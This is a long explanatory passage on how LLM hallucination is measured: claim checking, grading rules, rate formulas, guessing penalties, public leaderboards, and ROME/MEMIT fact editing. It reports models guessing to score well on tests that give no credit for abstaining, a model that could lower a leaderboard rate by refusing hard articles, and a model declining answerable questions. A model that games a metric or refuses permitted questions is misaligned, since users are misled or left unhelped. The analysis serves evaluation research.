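Min and colleagues checked each claim against the English Wikipedia. A claim's absence from Wikipedia is weak evidence that it is false, and annotators can easily miss a claim that is there. In one biography generated by Perplexity, annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirmed this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's.

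An automatic checker also needs evidence. Min and colleagues first asked ChatGPT to check claims without passages from Wikipedia. It estimated that InstructGPT's biographies were 82% supported, while human annotators had put the figure at 42.5%. With relevant passages in the prompt, its estimate fell to 47.6%. A model that checks claims from memory can make the same errors as the model it is checking.

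SAFE, a method published in 2024, keeps the splitting step but has a language model search Google for evidence. This covers far more than one encyclopaedia but can return less reliable pages. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in the SAFE procedure to save money. The two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The agreement is weaker for unsupported claims, which matter most for measuring hallucination, though *FactAlign* treats the change as minor. A correlation also cannot show whether one version consistently finds more unsupported claims than the other.

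For some tasks a narrow source is better. Ravichander and colleagues look up packages in the Python Package Index, the main public catalogue of Python software, and references in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. They also ask models about events that cannot have happened, such as a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. These checks are more definite but cover fewer claims. A reference passes if a paper with that title exists, even if the paper does not support the statement the model cites it for.

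The training data can also provide evidence of where a false claim came from. Ravichander and colleagues searched open training corpora and sorted hallucinated claims into three types. In type A, the correct fact was in the data. In type B, the data contained the false claim or the model took a fact out of context. In type C, neither the correct nor the false version appeared. Invented package names were often type B, while wrong claims about where US senators had studied were often type A.

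### Grading each claim

Grades for long answers often don't distinguish false claims from claims that nobody can check. Min and colleagues used three labels: supported, not supported, and irrelevant to the prompt. When they examined 30 of Perplexity's "not supported" claims, they found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. The relevant pages would probably have mentioned another seven if they were true, such as a film role missing from both the actress's page and the film's. Five were subjective, including praise for an actor that Perplexity had copied from a quotation in Wikipedia. Three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one involved a point on which Wikipedia contradicted itself.

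SimpleQA has three grades for short answers. It illustrates them with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

- An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" therefore counts as incorrect.
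- It is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, as with "I don't know".

The second rule is stricter than the one Kim and colleagues propose, which would not count a hedged error as a hallucination. Hedges also made the grades inconsistent. Haas and colleagues had the automatic grader mark the same responses ten times with a high degree of randomness, then read those whose grades varied most. These included soft refusals, approximate numbers, and correct answers with extra information. Under their revised instructions, if a response lists several candidate answers, the grader marks the one the response commits to. If it commits to none, the response counts as not attempted.

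They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. The reference figure for UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader had marked 8,333 incorrect. The new range, 8,199 to 8,365, includes that answer. On the same 1,073 questions, the change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. But some ranges are generous. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader now accepts any answer within about 100,000 of the true figure.

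Under the revised instructions, the grader must also ignore additional information unless it contradicts the reference answer. This makes the grades more consistent, but a response can name the right scorer, add an invented account of the match and still count as correct. SimpleQA grades therefore measure whether a model gives the requested fact and can miss hallucinations in the rest of the response.

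### Combining the grades

FActScore is the share of claims in an answer that the reference supports. If A is the set of claims in the answer,

score = (number of claims in A that the reference supports) / (number of claims in A)

The Lindqvist biography has one contradicted claim and two that the article leaves open, so its score depends on how the evaluator treats those two and on whether one error is enough to fail the whole answer:

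| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only supported claims as acceptable (FActScore) | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Count only contradicted claims as errors | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Leave out claims that the reference cannot settle | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Fail the answer if any claim is false (Liu and colleagues) | 1 false claim | Hallucinated |

The first rule suits a reference that should contain every relevant fact, such as the source document of a summary. Ravichander and colleagues apply it there even to true additions. It is harsh on an answer about a little-known botanist, because encyclopaedias omit most of what is true about a person. The second rule is too lenient, because a model could invent details that no source mentions without being penalised. Under the third, the open claims are not judged, but readers can't see how many there were. Reporting the three counts, 7, 1 and 2, would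 let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

All these rules also ignore how serious an error is and what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that scores well but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. SAFE's measure, F1@K, addresses part of this problem by setting a target of K supported claims. It combines precision, the supported share of the relevant claims, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1:

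F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K is 10, the Lindqvist biography has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.7. If K is 100, the value *FactAlign* uses, recall is 0.07 and F1 falls to about 0.13, so the measure rewards long answers. *FactAlign* follows SAFE in asking models for as many details as possible, which suits a large K but not the many users who want a short reply.

### How far automatic graders agree with people

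Human grading cost about $4 per biography in FActScore, so most evaluators use a program or another language model instead. Human graders also sometimes disagree. When Min and colleagues had two annotators label the same claims, the pair agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity.

The automatic graders that need the least computation compare words. ROUGE-L, originally a measure for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. Studies of hallucination often count any answer that scores below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference answer is "Jon Fosse", the correct reply "The Nobel Prize in Literature for 2023 went to the Norwegian author Jon Fosse" has 14 words and shares two with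 the reference, so it scores 4/16, or 0.25, and counts as a hallucination. The false reply "Jon Hansen" shares one word and scores 2/4, or 0.5, so it counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect on 200 answers by Mistral 7B, a small open model, to questions that people had typed into Google. The study compared the verdicts of three annotators on each answer with those of ROUGE-L and of a language model judge, GPT-4o-mini. Both methods flagged 95.7% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. But the annotators considered only 40.1% of the answers flagged by ROUGE-L to be wrong, and 73.6% of those flagged by GPT-4o-mini. These rates correspond to each method finding 67 of 70 wrong answers, with ROUGE-L flagging 167 answers in total and GPT-4o-mini flagging 91.

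The study deliberately sampled many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so its rates do not carry over to ordinary answers. It also counted every refusal as a hallucination. Even so, ROUGE did much worse than the judge on the same answers, which affects research on hallucination detectors. One simple detector flags answers to which the model gave a low probability. On Mistral's answers, it scored 0.85 with ROUGE's labels and 0.58 with the judge's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer length alone worked about as well as several more elaborate detectors. ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong, so a detector that mainly responds to length can look better than it is.

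Model judges make mistakes too, and the rate depends on the answers they grade. Wei and colleagues read 300 responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with SimpleQA's ChatGPT grader on only two. The same kind of grader marked 56 of the third person's 1,000 answers incorrect, but 15 of those were right. Those 15 were 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the apparent errors. Grading mistakes make up a larger share of reported hallucinations when the answers are better.

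An accurate average can also hide wrong labels. Min and colleagues report that their automatic estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores, but they used the best version of the estimator for each system, and no single version came that close for all three. ChatGPT labelled individual claims more accurately, but its estimates were often further off because its errors were usually unsupported claims labelled as supported. A smaller model combined with a second method made errors in both directions, which partly cancelled out. Such errors are acceptable when ranking systems, but not when telling a user which sentence in a biography is false.

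Labels for whole answers are less reliable than labels for single claims. When one false claim makes an answer a hallucination, one wrong grade can reverse the answer's label. In samples of 100, the model-based checkers in HALoGEN agreed with human annotation on 91% of claims in summaries, 92% of claims in simplified texts and 83% of verdicts about impossible meetings. If a checker is right about 91% of claims and its errors are independent, it grades every claim in a ten-claim answer correctly only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰).

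Most of these judges are from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Some researchers prefer to avoid such judges. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) uses only the parts of HALoGEN that it describes as checked by programs, so that its labels do not depend on a language model. But it includes the biographies, which HALoGEN grades with FActScore, and the automatic version of FActScore uses a language model.

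### Artificial worlds with known answers

If a program contains every fact about a world, labelling an answer requires no search for evidence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) apply their definition of hallucination to such worlds in *HalluWorld*. In one, the model reads a description of a grid of rooms with balls, keys and doors, and answers questions such as how many blue balls are visible. In another, it answers questions about a chess position, such as whether White can capture a given pawn, and a chess engine works out the correct answer. Answers take a fixed form, such as a number or "yes", so they need no splitting and leave little to interpret. *HalluWorld* also settles conflicts in advance. If a notice board in the grid contradicts what the model has observed, the observation counts as true.

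This control lets them change one condition at a time. GPT-4o gave false answers to 6.8% of the questions when they presented the grid as a list of objects, and to 13.6% when they drew it with text characters. The type of question mattered even more. GPT-5.5, using extended reasoning, was wrong on 0.4% of the grid questions about what was directly visible and on 25.3% of those about causes and effects, such as where a flood would spread. In chess, the same model's overall error rate was 0.3% with reasoning and 48.3% without.

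The labels are hard to dispute, but they cover errors that many people would not call hallucinations. Reporting 15 blue balls where there are 14 is a counting error, and misjudging the result of a chess move is a reasoning error. The fixed answer format also excludes the unrequested details that cause so many problems in biographies.

A third set of tests, closer to ordinary use, uses questions about records of an AI agent working on 110 software tasks at a computer's command line. Some of the questions test whether a model recognizes the limits of the evidence. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 23.1% on these, compared with 0.1% on the equivalent questions in the grid, so its caution in the artificial world did not carry over. The added realism also weakened the labels. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from the records, and Liu and colleagues kept those that the same model had rated as difficult and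 fully answerable. A program compares each response with the reference answer, but that answer now depends partly on how a language model read the record.

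## Turning labels into a hallucination rate

Once an evaluator has labelled every answer, developers and leaderboards divide by different totals to get a rate, and they call several of the results a "hallucination rate". The choice of total can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the labels.

### Three models and six measures

Suppose that three invented models answer the same 100 questions. Let R be the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and D the number of abstentions. Six common measures give these results:

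| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | R / W / D | 50 / 45 / 5 | 40 / 10 / 50 | 75 / 24 / 1 |
| Accuracy | R / (R + W + D) | 50% | 40% | 75% |
| Wrong among all questions | W / (R + W + D) | 45% | 10% | 24% |
| Wrong among answered | W / (R + W) | 47% | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong among not correct | W / (W + D) | 90% | 17% | 96% |
| Net score, errors cost 1 | R − W | 5 | 30 | 51 |
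| Net score, errors cost 3 | R − 3W | −85 | 10 | 3 |

The models rank C, A, B from best to worst by accuracy. The order reverses to B, A, C if we rank them by the share of wrong answers among the questions each model did not get right.

C comes last on that measure because the formula leaves out every question a model answered correctly. It divides C's 24 errors by only 25 questions, and A's 45 errors by 50. The result is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right one. C does this almost every time, which is a real fault because it means that C rarely recognizes the limits of its knowledge. But a random question from the set is still about half as likely to get a false answer from C as from A.

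The same measure can get worse when a model improves. Suppose B learns the answers to 30 questions on which it used to abstain. Its counts become 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 abstentions. It gives as many false answers as before, but its rate doubles from 17% to 33%.

The other measures also have weaknesses. The share of wrong answers among all questions is zero for a model that declines everything. The share among answered questions is zero for a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99. Accuracy treats a false answer and an abstention alike. The share among all questions most directly measures how many false statements a model will produce in ordinary use. The share among answered questions is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have.

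Real models show the same reversal. OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

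### When a guess is worth making

A net score includes both right and wrong answers, but someone has to decide how much an error costs. Let the error penalty L be the number of points a model loses for a wrong answer, when a right one earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score of answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

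Abstaining scores 0, so answering is the better choice when p − L(1 − p) is above 0. Rearranging gives

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

A model should answer if its chance of being right is above t, the guessing threshold, which is 50% at L = 1, 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when L = 1 and loses 0.6 when L = 3.

When L = 0, the threshold is also 0 and the expected score of answering is p. Any guess with some chance of being right, even a random date for a stranger's birthday, then beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a test scores every response 1 or 0 and gives abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention would earn the point, so it doesn't apply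 to questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, such as which of two people seen running from a crime scene was responsible.

The size of the penalty can decide which model scores highest. In the invented example, B and C tie at L = 2.5. An evaluator should prefer C if they think a false answer does less than 2.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and B if they think it does more. A scores below C at any penalty because C gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

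Penalties of this kind are older than language models. An earlier OpenAI preprint lists tests that use or have used them, including the Indian entrance examinations JEE, NEET and GATE, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America and former versions of the American SAT. An examiner can get the same effect by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for a blank and 0 for a wrong one. With t = 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the penalty L = 3. The two versions therefore reward the same choices, and someone who is 80% sure should answer under either.

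L has no natural value, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numbers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets L to 1. This is stricter than accuracy, but a model still gains on average by giving an answer that is 51% likely to be right, and few people would accept those odds in advice about medicines.

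### Stating the penalty in the question

If a test applies a penalty without stating it in the question, a model can't adjust to it, so its behavior will be too cautious for some penalties and too bold for others. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an open rubric, in which the question includes the scoring, for instance that an error loses 3 points or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. They call an ordinary question, which doesn't include the scoring, a closed rubric.

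They tested how the two kinds of rubric affect the case for adopting a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, independently. The same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user receives the first answer, and if they don't, the user receives "I don't know". The experiment applied this to all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and to four leading models of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In each cell below, the first number is the average score per question without the method and the second is the score with it:

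| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The closed scores at L = 0 are plain accuracy, which the method lowered for every model. Subtracting the score at L = 1 from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, this share fell from 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Losing 7 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 30 wrong ones is a net gain once the penalty for an error reaches about a quarter of the credit for a right answer. But a developer who wants a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave the method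 out.

With an open rubric, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). At L = 0 the prompt tells the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree. The small gains at L = 0, of 0.01 or 0.02, therefore come from having a second attempt. A developer could presumably do the same under a closed rubric and raise accuracy without any abstentions. The experiment shows that a system can do well at every penalty if it is told the penalty and changes its behaviour to match, but not that it can abstain without losing accuracy.

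Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour even without the method. At L = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by only 0.03. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still not enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the method, although the prompt explained the reward for abstaining. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored 0, higher than any of the four models at either setting.

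Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt asked for a best guess, so part of its low accuracy under the closed rubric came from declining questions it could have answered. The same effect reversed the ranking of two smaller models that Kalai and colleagues tested on the same questions. Under the closed rubric, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and o4-mini scored 20.6%. When the prompt told them to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers also rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions. Its weights were the same in both runs, so its "hallucination rate" of 21% or 77% depends partly on the prompt.

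Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Someone asking about a drug dose, for example, does not state a penalty for wrong answers, so the model has to judge from the question how much an error would matter. A closed rubric is closer to this ordinary use. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly in tests and still guess too readily when the prompt doesn't include any. Closed questions with penalties suited to each situation could test for this, but evaluators would have to agree on how bad each error is, which open rubrics were meant to make unnecessary.

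The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a method. It did not test the wider argument's prediction that developers would then adopt that method or train models differently, though the prediction is plausible. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn against reading the scores as a controlled comparison of the four models. There is also some doubt about which model one row describes, because *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* names GPT-5, while *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes published with the code, lists GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost of $2,778.56.

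Other researchers would change what the score measures instead of adding a penalty. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) argues that evaluators should consider the probability a model gives to every possible response, including abstention, not only the response it produces. Suppose two models give the same wrong date, one with 95% of its probability on that date and the other with 30% on it and 25% on "I don't know". Every measure in the first table gives them the same score, although the second model is much closer to abstaining. But a user sees only the date, so a better score of this kind may not mean that users see fewer false statements.

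### What widely used tests reward

Kalai and colleagues also checked how influential tests treat abstentions, using ten tests that appeared on four leaderboards in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests of general ability. The other two each use one test: SWE-bench, in which models must repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

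Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a helpful-looking reply that contains a false statement.

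Ten tests are a small sample, and abstention makes little sense in some of them. IFEval, for example, asks for texts that follow instructions such as avoiding commas, which no model needs to decline for lack of knowledge. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some reward "I don't know", but those get less attention than its main leaderboard. The finding matters more for SWE-bench, where a faulty repair scores the same as an admission that the model could not find a repair, even though a programmer may lose hours on the faulty one.

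Humanity's Last Exam requires models to state their confidence, and reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain why calibration error cannot serve as a hallucination rate. It measures how reliable the stated confidence is, not how many answers are false. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error.

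### Public leaderboards that measure different things

Three public leaderboards cited for hallucination or factual accuracy test different abilities and use different formulas. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is the closest to SimpleQA. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and test what a model can recall and whether it recognizes gaps in its knowledge (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

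Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, has a main score from −100 to 100. This is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1. The benchmark also reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Partly correct answers count in that total but not as errors. C came last on hallucination rate.

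A different model leads each of the three lists. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The published figures let us estimate how often two of these models were right and wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of all questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score together imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Per hundred questions, Fable therefore gives about nine more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty L, and they would tie at L slightly above 0.5.

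Very small models can have very low hallucination rates. In a mid-2026 edition, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion weights, with the lowest rate, 1%. By the formula, of the questions this model didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 1% and abstained or answered in part on the rest. That is useful, but a model can do it while getting very few answers right. OpenAI makes a similar point with a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

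According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. This rewards abstention, which most of the tests in the 2025 survey did not. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, the three invented models would earn 5.5 points (A), 8.2 (B) and 7.7 (C), so the cautious B would come first. But this formula could also lower a model's score for answering correctly. If C turned its only abstention into a right answer, its accuracy would rise to 76% and its hallucination rate to 100%, and its points would fall from 7.7 to 7.6.

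Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, measures hallucination in summaries. Its leaderboard gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and asks for a short summary of each that uses only the information in the article. Vectara's detection model gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The reported rate is the share of hallucinated summaries among those the model produced, which corresponds to "wrong among answered". Summaries are judged against the article, so adding information that is true but not in the article can still count as hallucination.

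A model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles, so Vectara separately reports how often each model wrote a summary. The company's chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles. Refusals can still lower a model's rate within that limit. If a model would hallucinate in 10 of 100 summaries but refuses five of those ten articles, its rate falls from 10% to 5 in 95, or 5.3%. The rate also depends on the length of the summaries. If every claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 15 claims has a 14% chance.

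When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Several larger models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, were above 10%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and did not make the top 25, but in the same period it came first on AA-Omniscience. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives its net score as 13, compared with 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, and attributes the lead mainly to accuracy.

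These two results are compatible because the leaderboards test different tasks. AA-Omniscience tests recall from memory, while Vectara gives the model a text to summarize and penalizes additions. Extensive knowledge helps with recall but is of little use in a summary restricted to its source. It might even make unsupported additions more likely, though neither leaderboard tests this. Vectara's figures are more relevant to a company choosing a model to summarize contracts, although Vectara also sells the detector used to produce them. For a student who asks a chatbot questions without giving it any documents, AA-Omniscience is more relevant.

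The FACTS Leaderboard, from Google, averages accuracy over four kinds of task: questions about images, questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, and long answers based on a document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary for journalists, reports that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. That wording treats everything short of full accuracy as a hallucination. If a model scores 67%, the other 33% can include refusals and incomplete answers as well as false ones. The average can also hide large differences between tasks. A model that scores 90, 50, 70 and 58 would tie with one that scores 67 on all four.

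### Sampling error, search and old questions

A rate from a limited number of questions is only an estimate. If a model is wrong on a share p of n questions, the usual margin of error, which covers the true rate in about 95% of samples, is roughly

± 2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For B, with 10 wrong answers in 100, this gives 10% plus or minus 6 points. With 4,326 questions the margin is at most 1.5 points, and for Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% on Vectara's articles it is about 0.8 points. The margin depends on the number of questions in the denominator, which can be much smaller than the number in the test. C's rate of 96% among questions it did not get right is based on only 25 questions, and one fewer error would change it to 92%. A method suited to such extreme rates gives a range of about 80% to 99% for C and 79% to 96% for A, so 100 questions are too few to tell which is worse on this measure.

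When two models answer the same questions, their scores can be compared more precisely than these separate margins allow, because a hard question tends to lower both. Kalai and colleagues used this pairing in their experiment. They randomly swapped each question's scores with and without the method, and repeated this 200,000 times to see how often chance would produce a difference as large as the real one. For the differences they mark as significant, that probability was below one in 100,000.

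Margins of error do not cover faults in the grading or differences in how someone ran the model. OpenAI reported that its small GPT-5 model answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and abstained on 52%. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini through a commercial service with default settings, it answered 16% correctly and abstained on 63%. With this many questions, sampling error is far too small to explain the six-point gap in accuracy. Because the way a model is run can change its score, leaderboards often list the same model several times, with different amounts of reasoning.

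Access to web search can change a result even more. OpenAI writes that some models come close to 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, while the four models in the experiment had between 37% and 71% under the closed rubric. Search probably explains much of that gap. The test measures what the model recalls when search is off, and how well the whole system finds and reads sources when it is on. Both are legitimate, but comparing one model with search to another without it shows little about either. Even with search, a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer, as OpenAI notes in its preprint.

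Questions also become less useful as models improve. Evaluators remove those that every model answers correctly, which makes the models look worse. Suppose an evaluator drops 20 questions that A, B and C all got right. C now has 55 right answers, 24 wrong ones and one abstention on 80 questions. Its accuracy falls from 75% to 69% and its share of wrong answers rises from 24% to 30%, although C has not changed. The measure on which C looked so bad, the share of wrong answers among questions it did not get right, has the advantage of staying at 96%, because it never included the deleted questions.

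Artificial Analysis removed such questions for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience and warns that most models score lower as a result. Easier questions are therefore unlikely to explain why the best net score rose from 13 in late 2025 to 54 in October 2026. Vectara replaced its original set of 1,000 articles because the leading models' rates had become too close to tell the models apart. Rates rose sharply on the new set, so comparing a model's old and new rates on that leaderboard doesn't show whether the model improved.

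A test can also become easier because its questions and answers are in the training data. SimpleQA has been freely available online since 2024, so a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them while searching. Artificial Analysis checked for this problem by publishing some of its questions and keeping others private, since a model that had memorized the published ones should do better on them. Across 86 models, net scores on the two groups correlated at 0.991, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. A single model could have trained on the test without changing the average much, but large exceptions are unlikely with a correlation this high. Vectara avoids the problem by keeping all its articles private, but this means nobody outside the company can check the labels.

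## Editing a fact in the weights with ROME and MEMIT

Model editing aims to change a trained model's answers about chosen facts without retraining it. Most methods do this by recalculating a small part of the weights. A developer might use model editing when a model consistently places a landmark in the wrong city. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive, and further training on the correct sentence often changes other answers as well.

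Much of the later work follows the pattern of two methods from 2022. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact at a time, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) changes thousands. Both start from a fact triple with a new object. For example, an editor might replace (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) with (Space Needle, located in, Paris). Most edits in this research are deliberately false, like this one, because a model could not have learned the new "fact" in training.

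### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They damaged the input and then searched for the hidden state whose repair would bring back the right answer. This procedure, causal tracing, takes three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The software saves the hidden state at every token and every layer.
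2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as they enter the model. The probability of "Seattle" falls, because the model has lost much of the information about which building the prompt names.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software replaces one damaged hidden state with the saved copy. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

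The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the corrupted run to the restored run measures how much that hidden state contributes to the answer. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps these contributions.

For 1,000 facts that GPT-2's largest version completed correctly, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. The map had two peaks. One lay at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model reads its prediction from there. The other lay at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48. Restoring that single state raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed. (A figure in the paper's appendix implies a smaller gain, of about 6.5 points.)

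Meng and colleagues then tested the MLP blocks and attention separately. Restoring one block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP blocks gave a gain of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored a hidden state while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while freezing attention in the same way made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name.

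Individual facts do not always follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". ROME still computes its edit at the last token of the subject in every case.

### Does the trace show where to edit?

Tracing was meant to identify which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 at many combinations of layer and token. On average across facts, the edits carried over best to rewordings when made at the last subject token around layer 18. This matched the average trace and seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

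In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two results fact by fact. If a trace locates a particular fact, an edit should succeed most at the layers where that fact's trace is strong. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at nine different layers. They measured success as the share of the possible gain in the new object's probability that the edit achieves. If an edit raises that probability from 20% to 80%, it achieves 60 of a possible 80 points, or 75%.

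In GPT-J, edits at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, were slightly less successful when the trace was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, trace strength and edit success were almost uncorrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for the lopsided result is that ROME rarely failed. Its average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the traces to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures, such as success on rewordings, and with other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where the storage location ought to matter more. Across all these experiments, the traces explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

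They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that a model often has a second set of layers that can produce the same answer. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the old fact was stored at the edited layer, and the old information may still be in the model.

Evidence still supports part of ROME's rationale. Tracing pointed to the last subject token, and edits there work better on average than edits at other tokens. In experiments, editing MLP weights also works better than editing attention weights. But the layer is now chosen by trying several and keeping the one that works best. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the relation between tracing results and editing success might differ in larger models or for other kinds of knowledge.

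### How ROME calculates the new weights

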